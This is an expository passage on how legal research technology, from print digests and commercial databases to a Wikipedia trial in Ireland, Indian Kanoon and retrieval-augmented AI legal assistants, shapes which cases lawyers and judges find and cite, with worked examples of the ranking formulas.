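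Kuh also predicts more "tilting at windmills", with lawyers advancing weak theories without realising they are weak. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think and to find fault with evidence that doesn't. She argues that the digest checked this habit, because a lawyer who wanted to dismiss an unfavourable case could see that West had filed it under the point in dispute. The digest also made forgotten cases hard to find. Someone looking for an uncited federal decision from before 1939 would probably have had to search four earlier sets of the digest, whereas a word search can put it on the first page of results.

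Findings about laundry and lines may not apply to lawyers, and Kuh presents these claims as predictions. She also writes that the researcher has complete control over the content of a search, which fits Boolean search better than ranked search. In ranked search, the researcher controls only the question, and the vendor's engineers decide how the program answers it.

One of Kuh's real examples is weaker than it first appears. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty for raping a child. A blogger soon pointed out that military law allowed it, which neither the parties nor the Court had noticed. Kuh suggests that researchers may have trusted a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases. But the lawyers who asked the Court to reconsider said the Court had overlooked a 2006 statute and a 2007 executive order, and a more complete collection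 of cases might not have revealed either.

Citation stickiness rose in the Fourth Circuit after 1957, but that cannot show whether lawyers began to frame their arguments differently. Kuh cites one count of the arguments themselves, taken from Massachusetts briefs in cases that raised new questions. The share that reasoned by analogy fell modestly, from 56% in 1956–65 to 48% in 1993–2003, and much else changed over those forty years.

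### What opinions cite

Hellyer (2005), in *Assessing the Influence of Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, had already collected the measurable differences that commentators expected between print and computer research and looked for them in 180 opinions of the California Supreme Court. According to Kuh's summary, he found no sign that electronic research had led the court to cite more cases, more cases from other jurisdictions, more recent cases, more electronic sources or more secondary sources, such as textbooks and articles.

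His study is good evidence against the idea that computers quickly transformed what a leading court cited. But a state's highest court has clerks, a library and usually well-prepared lawyers, so it is the kind of court least likely to depend on one search tool. The study also does not test Kuh's predictions about weak arguments, because judges can leave a weak argument's authorities out of the opinion. And the number, age and type of citations can stay the same while the cases themselves change. If the two invented decisions, *Harmon* and *Ruiz*, were both Californian and from roughly the same period, citing *Harmon* in place of *Ruiz* would matter a great deal to the tenant but would not change any of the study's totals.

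Federal trial courts cite far more than they used to. Devins and Klein (2017), in *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, drew 200 district court decisions at random for every tenth year from 1932 to 2012. The average opinion cited 0.8 federal appeals court decisions in 1932, 2.4 in 1982 and 6.8 in 2012. Most of that growth came after databases arrived. Devins and Klein describe citation frequency as a matter of taste and practice, not as a sign that precedents had come to matter more, and note that many of the later citations appear in long strings.

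To study whether district judges accept what higher courts have said, they used the codes that editors of Shepard's citator give each citation. They left out neutral mentions, which are by far the most common, and compared how often judges followed a precedent with how often they resisted it. Resistance nearly always meant distinguishing the precedent, as in 100 of the 116 instances in their 1,800 decisions where judges resisted their own court of appeals. From 1932 to 1972, district judges resisted a substantial share of the precedents that might have controlled their cases. From 1982, and especially in the most recent twenty years, they became much more likely to follow them.

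Higher courts can learn that a rule works badly when lower courts resist it. In *Schwinn* (1967), the Supreme Court made it automatically illegal for manufacturers to restrict where or to whom dealers could resell their goods. Over the next nine years, lower courts distinguished the case 35 times and followed it 23 times. When the Court abandoned the rule in 1977, it mentioned their efforts to limit it. If judges treat every apparently relevant precedent as decisive, higher courts get less of this feedback.

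Devins and Klein suggest that electronic research may explain some of the shift. Changes in legal research are the first of five possible causes they discuss, followed by judges' growing reliance on law clerks, heavier caseloads, the rise of the administrative state, and the Supreme Court's increasing support for a strict hierarchy of courts. They call this part of the article speculation, and their counts do not separate one cause from another. A word search could turn up a sentence from an appeals court opinion that seems to fit the facts exactly, and a busy judge might quote it without asking whether it was necessary to the decision. But reliance on clerks or a crowded docket could produce the same result.

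The finding also seems to conflict with Kuh's expectation that electronic researchers would distinguish unfavourable cases more readily. Both could be right, because Kuh was writing mainly about lawyers, and Devins and Klein about judges. Lawyers may now try to distinguish more precedents while judges accept fewer of these attempts, but none of these studies counted both.

### Unpublished opinions

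The effect of databases is easiest to see in the rules on unpublished opinions. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the U.S. federal courts, recommended that appeals courts publish only opinions of general value as precedents. Over the following decade the courts adopted plans to do so, and many also forbade lawyers to cite unpublished opinions. The policy saved shelf space and research time. The ban on citation also seemed fair, because unpublished opinions usually went only to the parties, so a frequent litigant such as the government could collect opinions that its opponents would never see.

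Lexis and Westlaw weakened both reasons by carrying unpublished opinions alongside published ones. The E-Government Act of 2002 then required the appeals courts to put all their opinions online. Kuh reports that judges had meanwhile begun to write substantial reasoning into opinions marked as unpublished, and that lawyers relied on and cited these opinions, often in breach of the rules. When the federal rules committee held hearings on the question, supporters of change repeatedly pointed to the databases. They argued that anyone could now read the same opinions as the government, and that searching them would not burden ordinary lawyers.

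The committee's proposal became Rule 32.1 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure in 2006. It requires federal courts of appeals to let lawyers cite unpublished federal opinions issued from 2007 onwards. Technology was one argument for the rule, but some supporters also thought that keeping opinions out of view let courts decide similar cases inconsistently. But as Kuh observes, hardly anyone could have detected such inconsistencies before databases made it possible to read unpublished opinions in bulk.

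Whalen, Uzzi and Mukherjee (2017), in *Common Law Evolution and Judicial Impact in the Age of Information*, describe the change as a great expansion of the precedent that lawyers can cite. They also write that the committee suggested treating all federal opinions equally, but the rule doesn't go that far. Each appeals court still chooses which opinions to leave unpublished and how much weight to give them. As a result, American lawyers can easily find and cite an unpublished opinion that may bind no one, whereas the unreported Australian judgments bound lower courts in theory but nobody could find them.

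Lexis had recently made transcripts of unreported Court of Appeal judgments much easier to obtain, and lawyers were citing them more often. In *Roberts Petroleum v Bernard Kenny* (1983), Lord Diplock objected to this habit, and the House of Lords, Britain's highest court, stopped letting lawyers cite such transcripts without special permission. To get it, a barrister had to assure the court that the transcript stated a relevant principle of law that was binding on the Court of Appeal and whose substance did not appear in any reported judgment.

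Gageler argues that case law's authority depends on technology, because a later court can use a judgment only if someone has recorded and published it. Before the nineteenth century, private reporters did this so unevenly that Sir John Holt, an English chief justice, reportedly complained that one series would make judges look like "a parcel of blockheads". Authorised reports, which began in England in 1865, left the selection to editors whom lawyers trusted, creating what Gageler describes as a de facto system of quality and volume control. Lexis let lawyers bypass those editors, and Lord Diplock's rule was an attempt to stop them.

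American judges had similar worries about Rule 32.1. Judge Myron Bright told the committee that many of the lawyers who appeared in appeals lacked the judgment to cite unpublished opinions only when they mattered. Judge Diane Wood feared that worthwhile opinions would get lost among the rest, and compared the problem to the end of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, when workers hide the ark in an enormous warehouse full of boxes. Practising lawyers replied that they often cited unpublished opinions because the published ones left gaps.

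The stock of precedent keeps growing while the amount one person can master stays about the same, so each lawyer knows a shrinking share of it. Whalen and colleagues call this the "burden of knowledge", a term they borrow from research on innovation. Editors used to narrow the stock before lawyers began to search. Once courts allow lawyers to cite whatever is in the database, the search program does more of the sorting.

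## Does making a case easier to find make judges cite it more?

If search programs now do much of the sorting, the cases they make easy to find should be cited more. Comparisons between the print and computer eras cannot test this, because too much else changed over the same decades. Suppose courts cited *Ruiz*, the invented leaking-gutter case, twice a year before a new search tool arrived and four times a year afterwards. The tool may have helped lawyers find it, but two hard winters could also have produced more lawsuits about icy steps, or judges may have begun to cite more cases of every kind, as American federal trial judges did between 1982 and 2012.

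Comparing famous and obscure cases from the same year also can't by itself show whether visibility increases citations. Courts probably cite cases with a Wikipedia article more than cases without one, but volunteers tend to write about cases that already matter, so the citations may have led to the articles.

A fair test compares cases or courts that were similar until only some of them got the new tool. Researchers have come close to this in Ireland, where they chose the cases at random, and in India, where a free search site added courts one group at a time.

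### The Wikipedia trial

The Irish trial used Wikipedia because its articles rank high in ordinary web searches. A Google search for a case name often shows the Wikipedia article near the top of the results and a panel of text from Wikipedia beside them. Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, picked Ireland because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases. This let them write new articles about important decisions, whereas many of the leading American cases already had articles.

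The researchers selected 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2017 and sorted them into 77 pairs. The cases in each pair dealt with different topics but came from the same year and area of law, and courts and newspapers had mentioned them about equally often. Law students at Maynooth University wrote a Wikipedia article on each decision. The researchers published one randomly chosen article from each pair and withheld the other. They published seven articles in April 2019, four that October and the remaining 66 in May 2020, and counted citations to the decisions until the end of 2020.

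The estimated effect is the change in monthly citations to cases whose articles were published, minus the change for cases whose articles were not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The subtraction matters because the pandemic and the courts' holidays reduced citations to both groups. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included part of that fall in the estimated effect of the articles.

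Publishing an article added about 0.12 citations a month to a case that had been getting 0.52, an increase of 23%. This overall result is only marginally significant. If the articles had had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, or 12 times in 100 by a simpler calculation that ignores the pairs.

The results by court are much clearer. The Irish High Court hears serious cases first, and appeals go from there to the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. In High Court judgments, an article added 0.129 citations a month to an average of 0.193, a 66% increase that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. In the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Dropping any one pair did not eliminate the High Court result, so no single popular case explains it.

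The 66% increase amounts to only one extra High Court citation per case roughly every eight months. Across all 77 articles, that is about 85 extra citations by the end of 2020. Most of the articles had been online for only seven months by then, which is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

The commercial database that supplied the data labels a citation positive when the judge relies on the case, negative when the judge distinguishes it, and neutral when the judge mentions it as part of the legal background. More than four-fifths of the increase in the High Court was in neutral citations. Positive citations rose by 85%, though from a very low base. The articles therefore mainly led judges to treat a case as relevant, and less often to base their decisions on it.

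The trial also does not show whether the extra citations replaced citations to other cases. The cases in each pair concerned different topics, so a judge would rarely have had to choose between them. A High Court judge who cited one of the published cases may have added it to the usual authorities or used it in place of another case that would have served as well. The researchers checked 26 of the pairs for signs that an article had led judges to the unpublished case and found none, but they did not track citations to the many other cases that judges might have cited instead.

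### Page views, borrowed words and busy judges

Cases whose articles had more page views gained more citations, as we would expect if the articles caused the increase. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers randomised publication but not readership. A case might attract both readers and citations because lawyers were arguing about it that year. The comparison also seems to include the unpublished articles, which nobody could view, since it uses twice as many monthly observations as the published ones could have supplied. If so, it partly repeats the main finding.

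Thompson and colleagues also looked for the articles' wording in later judgments. They compared the words in each judgment with those in the article on the case it cited, giving distinctive words more weight than common ones. Students had written articles on all 154 cases, so the unpublished articles provided a baseline for how similar a judgment would be to an article nobody had read. After publication, judgments became more similar to the published articles than to the unpublished ones.

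The similarity remained when the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the cases, which suggests that someone had absorbed the students' own explanations. Thompson and colleagues treat this as clear proof that people used Wikipedia for its content and not merely to find the judgment. The evidence is weaker than that, because several versions of the test are not statistically significant at the usual level. The similarity score also doesn't show how much was borrowed, which could be a few phrases or something more.

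The study attributes the difference between courts to workload. High Court judges have to hear witnesses and establish the facts before they apply the law, while appeal judges mostly take the facts as given. The High Court also had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the two higher courts. Its president said on retiring that it needed 17 or 18 more judges. People with little time take shortcuts, such as using a summary that appears in an ordinary web search.

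This is plausible, but the trial did not vary anyone's workload, and the courts differ in other ways. Supreme Court judges were citing decisions of their own court, which they may already have known well. Lawyers on appeal have also argued the case once already and had longer to collect authorities.

Thompson and colleagues had no access to the lawyers' written arguments, so they could not tell whether judges, their assistants or the lawyers had read the articles. In American federal appeals courts, about half of the cases cited in opinions also appear in the briefs, so much of the effect could well have come through the lawyers. An Irish judge also receives a joint "book of authorities" from the parties, with copies and often summaries of the cases they rely on.

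The researchers offer one indirect reason to think that judges or their staff used Wikipedia. If only lawyers had used it, both sides would have done so, and judges would have distinguished the cases with published articles more often as well as relied on them more. Negative citations hardly rose. But they were rare from the start, averaging 0.42 for each of the 154 cases, against 3.0 positive and 22 neutral ones. Even if negative citations had grown by the same percentage as positive ones, the increase would have been tiny and easy to miss. The difference the researchers found between the two increases is only marginally significant.

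### Indian Kanoon and the staggered comparison

Sushant Sinha announced Indian Kanoon, a free search site for Indian law, in January 2008. Commercial databases charged around $1,500 for Supreme Court cases alone, and few lawyers in the lower courts subscribed. At first Indian Kanoon held only Supreme Court judgments and national legislation. Sinha then added the judgments of India's regional high courts in groups, mostly between 2008 and 2011. These judgments bind the district courts below, where most lawsuits begin.

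*Impact of free legal search on rule of law* (Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the uneven timing to estimate the site's effects from 2005 to 2015. Its method extends difference-in-differences to many places that change at different dates. Suppose the high court for state A joins Kanoon and monthly filings in A's district courts rise from 10,000 to 14,000. Meanwhile, filings in state B, which has not joined, rise from 8,000 to 9,000. B's increase of 1,000 is used as an estimate of how much A's filings would have risen without Kanoon, so the estimated effect is 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000. This is right only if filings in A and B would have changed by the same amount without Kanoon, an assumption known as parallel trends.

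The calculation can go wrong when B joins later. Say B's filings then rise from 9,000 to 13,000, while A's keep rising from 14,000 to 19,000 because people there are still learning to use the site. Using A as the comparison gives an estimated effect on B of 4,000 − 5,000 = −1,000, so Kanoon seems to have reduced filings when it increased them. Econometricians call a comparison like this a "forbidden comparison". Bhupatiraju and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing places that had joined only with places that had not joined yet.

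The reported changes are large. The table gives the average for each measure over the whole period and the estimated effect of Kanoon. Figures in the first four rows are per state and month, and the rest are per high court and month.

| Measure | Average | Estimated effect of Kanoon |
|---|---|---|
| District court filings | 13,200 | +6,900 (52%) |
| District court decisions | 9,200 | +8,300 (90%) |
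| District court cases pending over a year | 386,700 | +105,600 (27%), marginally significant |
| District court cases later appealed | 97 | +44 (45%) |
| High court filings | 3,100 | −1,200 (37%) |
| High court decisions | 2,500 | −1,000 (42%) |
| High court cases pending over a year | 74,200 | +20,900 (28%) |

Appeals grew roughly in step with cases, so the share of district court cases appealed did not change significantly. The share of appeals that appellants withdrew rose by 2.6 percentage points, and the share in which the high courts overturned the district court's decision fell by 13 points, against an average of 25%. Bhupatiraju and colleagues suggest that people who could read the precedents had a better idea of their chances. High court filings fell, mostly in civil cases, and they suggest this was because litigants learned which disputes belonged in other courts or tribunals,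 or saw that the precedents were against them and did not sue.

The direction of these effects is believable, but their sizes are less certain. In the district court data, only the high courts of Himachal Pradesh and Sikkim had yet to join after January 2011, so from then on the whole comparison relied on these two small Himalayan states. Himachal Pradesh has about 7 million people and Sikkim about 600,000, while Uttar Pradesh has 200 million. The estimates also measure changes in thousands of filings rather than in percentages. If filings had doubled everywhere for reasons unconnected with Kanoon, a state that began with 20,000 a month would have gained 20,000 and one that began with 500 would have gained 500, and this method would attribute the difference to Kanoon. Bhupatiraju and colleagues found no sign that the states were already diverging in the four years before they joined, but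 growth could still have differed later.

Their results for companies are another reason for caution. They estimate that Kanoon raised the income of large Indian firms by 39% and their assets by 53%. They find this plausible because Indian businesses faced very slow courts and constantly changing regulations, with little legal information. In a more representative survey of manufacturers, the estimates were all below 10%. A free search site could have helped businesses, but a 53% increase in large companies' assets looks more like a sign that the states differed in other ways.

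The paper's main findings include no effect on citations. Bhupatiraju and colleagues extracted the citations from 5.6 million judgments and used the All India Reporter, a long-established series of law reports, to study how high courts cite cases, but they left that analysis to an appendix and drew no conclusion from it in the paper. The Kanoon study is therefore evidence that free search can change who goes to court and which appeals people pursue, but it does not establish that judges cited different cases or more of them.

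A later experiment on the same site comes closer to testing search results themselves. According to its registration, Chen, Nagarathinam and Sinha (2024), in *Impact of Legal Access on Downstream Judicial and Economic Outcomes*, planned to send regular emails to a random half of 100,000 users, explaining an improved version of Kanoon with more relevant search results, a search for precedents and a better virtual assistant. They planned to measure users' satisfaction, legal knowledge and firms' finances, but not citations. Because the emails promoted all the new features together, the design could not separate the effect of better search results from the rest.

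### What carries over to AI assistants

The Irish trial is the better guide, mainly because its articles covered judgments that lawyers could already get. The Irish courts' website carried virtually every written Supreme Court judgment since 2001. The articles only made some of them quicker to reach and easier to understand, and that was enough to change what High Court judges cited. An AI legal assistant does something similar when it shows lawyers short summaries of a few judgments they could already get. Thompson and colleagues make this connection themselves, noting that vLex, a legal database company, had begun to write case summaries with language models by 2023.

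Professional disapproval did not prevent the effect either. Wikipedia warns readers that an article may not have been checked by anyone with the right expertise, and an Irish High Court judge once said a lawyer was sensible not to rely on passages that cited the site. Lawyers have less reason to hesitate over a research product sold by a legal publisher. If the workload explanation is correct, such a product should most influence the busiest lawyers and judges, who also have the most reason to buy one.

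The 66% increase in the Irish trial does not estimate the effect of a better position in a ranking, because the trial compared cases that had a Wikipedia article with cases that had none. The 77 articles also had almost no competition, since nearly every Irish case on Wikipedia was there because of the experiment. An assistant searches a collection that may hold thousands of decisions on the same subject, and moving one of them up the list moves others down.

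People may also have found the Irish articles by searching for a case they already knew by name. A judge's assistant, for example, might look up a case named in a lawyer's written argument, and the article can then affect whether the judge cites the case and how the judge describes it. A lawyer who asks an AI assistant about ice on shared steps, however, may never have heard of *Ruiz*, and the ranking can determine whether that lawyer ever does. If most readers of the Irish articles began with a name, the trial provides little evidence about how ranking affects which cases lawyers discover, and that effect could be larger.

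The Indian results probably carry over to fewer places. Kanoon removed a price that had kept many people from reading case law at all, and its effects in the district courts may depend on how little access to case law lawyers there had before. An assistant that a firm buys on top of its existing databases changes access much less. Free or cheap assistants could repeat more of the Indian experience where case law is still expensive. Indian Kanoon's *Premium Features Overview* now advertises a paid assistant that answers legal questions from the site's database and links each answer to judgments.

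Kanoon also changed which judgments the site covered, whereas an assistant ranks judgments already in its collection. Adding a high court's decisions makes all of them easier to find at once, so it cannot show what would happen if the software favoured some of them over others.

Indian lawyers often start their research on Kanoon, then use a paid database for the details and formal citation because courts don't accept Kanoon as a source. The finished document doesn't show that they used Kanoon. Similarly, if a lawyer finds a case through an AI assistant, reads it in full and cites it in the usual form, the citation looks the same as if they had found the case in a digest.

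## How does an AI legal assistant choose which cases to use?

AI legal assistants that search case law usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents found by a search. The model reads only a tiny part of the collection, so most of the choosing happens before it starts. The search runs several programs in sequence, each passing a shorter or reordered list to the next. Dubrov (2026) recommends this kind of pipeline as the default for product search, and published designs for legal search are similar.

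### From opinions to passages

An AI legal assistant can retrieve only the cases in the collection it searches, and one kind of search may miss some of those. CourtListener, a free site for American case law, is run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. According to the nonprofit's *The Citegeist Relevancy Engine*, the site's search by meaning leaves out decisions only a few words long, such as "AFFIRMED", because they mean little on their own. A keyword search can still find them.

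Software then splits each opinion into passages, because a single embedding can't capture much detail from a forty-page opinion. CourtListener's passages hold up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), very roughly 380 words. Neighbouring passages share two sentences so that some context carries over (Free Law Project, *Semantic Search*, 2025). Search systems commonly rank each opinion by its best-matching passage.

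Splitting an opinion into passages can help the system find a case like the invented *Ruiz*. Most of that opinion is about plumbing, so one embedding of the whole text would resemble that of a plumbing case. After the split, the paragraphs on the landlord's liability have their own embedding and can match a question about icy steps. But a passage loses its context. A paragraph summarising the losing side's argument may match the question as closely as the paragraph that rejects it, and a paragraph on its own may not show whether it is a passing remark or part of the ruling.

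### Comparing meanings

An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, 768 of them in CourtListener's case. The software does this for the whole collection in advance. When a lawyer types a question, it makes an embedding of the question too and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p, each a list of n numbers:

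cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) ÷ (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the question's embedding were (3, 4). A passage at (6, 8) scores 50 ÷ (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, because it points in the same direction. A passage at (4, 3) scores 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one at (4, −3) scores 0.

The score reflects the kind of similarity the model learned in training. Free Law Project further trained an existing open model on 2,828 passages from 315 opinions. For each passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one question that matched it and a similar-looking one that did not. After this training, the model scored the matching question as closer to the passage more than 99% of the time, up from 96.3%. But choosing between two questions is far easier than finding one passage among millions, and Free Law Project warns that real users may phrase their questions differently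 from GPT-4o.

Choices made before cases are ranked can also change which ones come up. CaseLink, a research system that ranks cases by cosine similarity, first has a language model summarise each case's facts in 50 words. Donabauer and Kruschwitz (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval*, reran CaseLink on Canadian cases and got results quite different from those its developers had reported. When they used an open model to write the summaries instead, CaseLink did better on two of the three test sets. A lawyer using such a system would have no reason to think that hidden summaries affected the results.

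### Matching words

Embeddings handle synonyms well, so they should connect a question about icy steps with an opinion about "frozen runoff on the stoop". They are worse at exact references. *Hybrid Retrieval for Law, and the Citation-to-a-Subsection Problem*, from Vaquill, a company that sells legal search, gives the example of section 512(c) of the American copyright statute, which embeddings can confuse with section 512(a). The two subsections protect different kinds of internet business, but their wording is similar.

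BM25 has the opposite strengths. It scores a document by adding up, for each word in the query:

rarity × f(k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁(1 − b + b × length ÷ average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n the number containing the word. If "landlord" appears in 50,000 of a million opinions and "gutter" in 500, their rarities are about 3.0 and 7.6. In an opinion of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1, and ten occurrences multiply it by only 1.96. An opinion that uses "gutter" once therefore gets 7.6 points for the word, while one that uses "landlord" ten times gets 5.9.

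*Legal-R1* (Pang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval of Chinese statutes with 769 questions that each had a matching provision. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query, achieved 78% recall, compared with 41% for an embedding model called text2vec. The gap probably overstates the advantage of matching words, because a language model wrote the questions from legal materials and may have reused the provisions' wording. The result is also for only one embedding model.

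### Merging the two lists

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. They can't simply add the scores, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and a BM25 score can be 5 or 50. As Vaquill explains, reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each document's position on the two lists:

fused score = 1 ÷ (k + embedding rank) + 1 ÷ (k + BM25 rank)

The fusion constant k is often 60. The table applies the formula to five invented cases. Case B, for example, ranks second by embeddings and first by BM25, so its score is 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325. The last column shows what happens if the system multiplies E's score by 1.1 because a higher court decided it.

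| Case | Embedding rank | BM25 rank | Fused score | Score with 1.1 multiplier for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.0320 | 0.0320 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.0320 | 0.0320 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 0.0315 | 0.0315 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0.0308 | 0.0338 |

E was last on both lists and is now first overall. Any multiplier above about 1.057 would have been enough. The scores are this close because k is 60, so first place on a list adds 1/61 to a case's score and fifth place adds 1/65, which is only 6% less. If k were 0, B would score 1.5 and E 0.4, and a 1.1 multiplier would raise E only to 0.44, leaving it last. With k at 60, the same multiplier lets a case ranked seventh on both lists overtake one ranked first on both.

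The formula also favors cases that appear on both lists, even far down. A case in fiftieth place on each scores 0.0182, while a case that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other scores 0.0164. If the *Ruiz* opinion mentioned only frozen runoff, it might rank first by embeddings but miss the cutoff for the BM25 list. Dozens of weaker matches could then rank above it.

### Adding weight for courts and citations

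Neither search accounts for a case's legal weight. A trial judge's opinion may match a question as closely as a Supreme Court ruling does. Some designers therefore add a score based on which court decided the case, how often later cases cite it, or both.

Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for people whose videos or other posts a website has removed after a copyright complaint. Such people can often rely on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some uses of protected work, such as criticism and teaching. The system searches 283 opinions from 209 fair-use cases and ranks them by a weighted sum:

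score = w₁ × text similarity + w₂ × citation score + w₃ × court score

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the user sets the three weights by hand so that they add up to 1. The citation score comes from PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, in which a citation from a much-cited opinion counts for more than one from a rarely cited opinion. The court score applies the same method to the courts, following the routes that appeals take.

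With equal weights, authority can easily outweigh text. A case with the highest citation and court scores gets 0.667 even if its text doesn't match the question at all. An opinion that matches perfectly but has no citations and comes from a court at the bottom of the scale gets 0.333. This weighting makes some sense here because every case in the collection is about fair use, but it would be a poor rule for a general database.

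Ho and colleagues compared equal weights with text similarity alone on 20 copyright complaints that courts had never resolved. With equal weights, the average PageRank of the retrieved opinions rose from 0.026 to 0.213, and their average text similarity fell from 0.753 to 0.521. The rise in PageRank proves little, since the equal-weight ranking was based partly on PageRank. The researchers did not test whether the answers improved, and they note that the lower similarity might make the analysis worse. They also found that PageRank undervalues *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, an important 2023 Supreme Court ruling on fair use, because later courts have had little time to cite it. The court score should partly offset this, since a Supreme Court ruling gets the full court score as soon as it is issued.

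Legal-R1, the system with the test on Chinese statutes, also searches 53,277 criminal judgments, only 195 of them from high people's courts. It gives a judgment an authority score of 1.1 if a high people's court decided it, 1.05 for an intermediate court and 1.0 for a local one. The system normalises these scores and puts them into a weighted sum, α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority, instead of multiplying by them as in the invented example. Their effect therefore depends on α. If α were 0.8 and the scores were not normalised, a high court's judgment would gain 0.02 over a local court's, enough to overtake one whose relevance score was less than 0.025 higher. Pang and colleagues describe the scores as a light preference that still allows a more relevant local judgment to rank higher.

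The system then subtracts points from a judgment whose sentence resembles that of one it has already selected. To compare sentences, it converts each into a number. For example, fifteen years in prison becomes 5,400, and a suspended three-year term becomes 216. The person asking should see a range of outcomes instead of five judgments with the same sentence.

Pang and colleagues credit this reranking with making the evidence more reliable, but the measured gain is small. Their trained system averaged 60.28 across two Chinese legal benchmarks with full reranking and 59.55 with only the merged lists. For the untrained model, reranking lowered the average from 55.91 to 54.67. The comparison covers the reranking of both statutes and cases, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the court scores.

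CourtListener boosts cases from higher courts in its search results and lowers older ones. Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, describes its rule for courts as "The higher the court, the more important the result." In mid-2026, it listed a boost for much-cited cases as "coming soon".

Court weights don't reflect whether a case binds the court in question. For a federal trial judge in Manhattan, an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would get the same boost as one from the Second Circuit, although only the Second Circuit's is binding. The lawyer or the software can solve this by limiting the search to the right courts. Court weights also would not help a tenant's lawyer find *Ruiz* when it ranks below *Harmon*, the invented case with the one-day rule for ice, because the same court decided both.

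### Reranking, and the passages the model reads

A reranker is a second model that reorders the best results from the first search. An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, whereas the most common kind of reranker reads them together, which makes it more accurate but much slower. Elganayni and Saleh (2026) tested a small reranker in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, and it took about 80 milliseconds to score 50 passages. At that speed, a million passages would take about 27 minutes. The reranker therefore scores only the top of the first list, and it can't move up a case that ranked too low to be included.

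The tests used 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, with answers citing paragraphs that experts considered authoritative. In the basic version, an embedding model found the ten passages most similar to the question, and a language model wrote an answer from them.

One question was how the European Court of Human Rights distinguishes the right of transgender people to marry from that of same-sex couples. In paragraph 81 of *I. v. UK*, the key passage, the Court explains why a total ban on marriage for a transgender person destroys the essence of the right. That paragraph ranked 46th by similarity, and the model received only ten passages, several of them from one later judgment, *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria*. Its answer traced the history of the case law but left out the essence-of-the-right test. When Elganayni and Saleh used their reranker on the first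 50 results, the paragraph moved up to third.

A second question asked about disclosing electronic evidence to the defence in a criminal case, but eight of the ten passages retrieved were about press freedom. They seem to have matched the words "criteria" and "disclosure", and the model presented the tests for balancing privacy against free expression as if they governed criminal evidence. The one useful passage ranked eighth. After reranking, it came first, and the answer began with the right doctrine.

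In the benchmark, the paragraphs the experts had cited ranked 37th on average among the first 50 results retrieved by similarity. A random order would have put them at about 25th. Similarity was useful for picking 50 passages out of the whole collection but worse than chance at ordering them. Reranking with a language model brought the average to 11th or 12th, depending on the model.

To train the reranker, Elganayni and Saleh removed passages from the language model's input and measured how much each removal changed the probability of its answer. The reranker learned to predict that effect. It therefore favours passages that affect a language model's answer, which are not always the ones a judge would follow. They acknowledge that the reranker could reinforce the model's biases.

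The answers improved modestly. The share of cited sentences supported by their sources rose from 75% to 80% with one model and from 73% to 76% with the other. The score for citing exactly the same paragraphs as the experts stayed at about 10 out of 100 or below. Both models were small and, by 2026, old. Current models can read far more than ten passages, and a cutoff of 50 would have included the paragraph from *I. v. UK* without a reranker. But longer inputs cost more, so every assistant still needs a cutoff.

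The language model then decides which passages to cite. It may not have seen the court's own words, because some systems condense judgments first. In Legal-R1, one model reduces each judgment to its key facts, court, outcome and sentence, and another writes the answer from these notes. Removing the condensing step lowered the system's score on one benchmark from 57.36 to 52.95, while removing the reranking by a language model left it almost unchanged at 57.35.

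A model can also cite cases from its training data that no search returned. LawSites' *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI* (2025) describes a product that lets lawyers use general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The product checks any legal citations it recognises in the models' answers against the Shepard's citator. This check can catch an invented case, but a real case from training can still reach the answer without being ranked.

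### When the model writes its own searches

In the pipeline described so far, the software searches once for each question. Newer assistants use agents, which are language models that run searches, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent can make up for a poor first ranking by searching again with different terms.

In Legal-R1, one model, which Pang and colleagues call the Lawyer, chooses at each step whether to search statutes, search past cases or stop. In one example, a user asked whether courts automatically blacklist a debtor who misses a 25-day deadline. The agent found the article that sets out the criteria for blacklisting, which depend on the debtor's ability to pay. It then searched for the definition of that ability, for exemptions, and finally for a case showing how courts apply the rules. It answered that blacklisting is not automatic. A single search on the user's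 words might have returned only the first article.

On one benchmark, the trained agent averaged 2.33 rounds of searching and reasoning per question, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model with the same kind of search. It used about twice as much text and scored higher. When Pang and colleagues forced it to search exactly once or exactly three times, it did worse than when it chose how many times to search. This supports letting the agent choose, although the forced versions also used different instructions.

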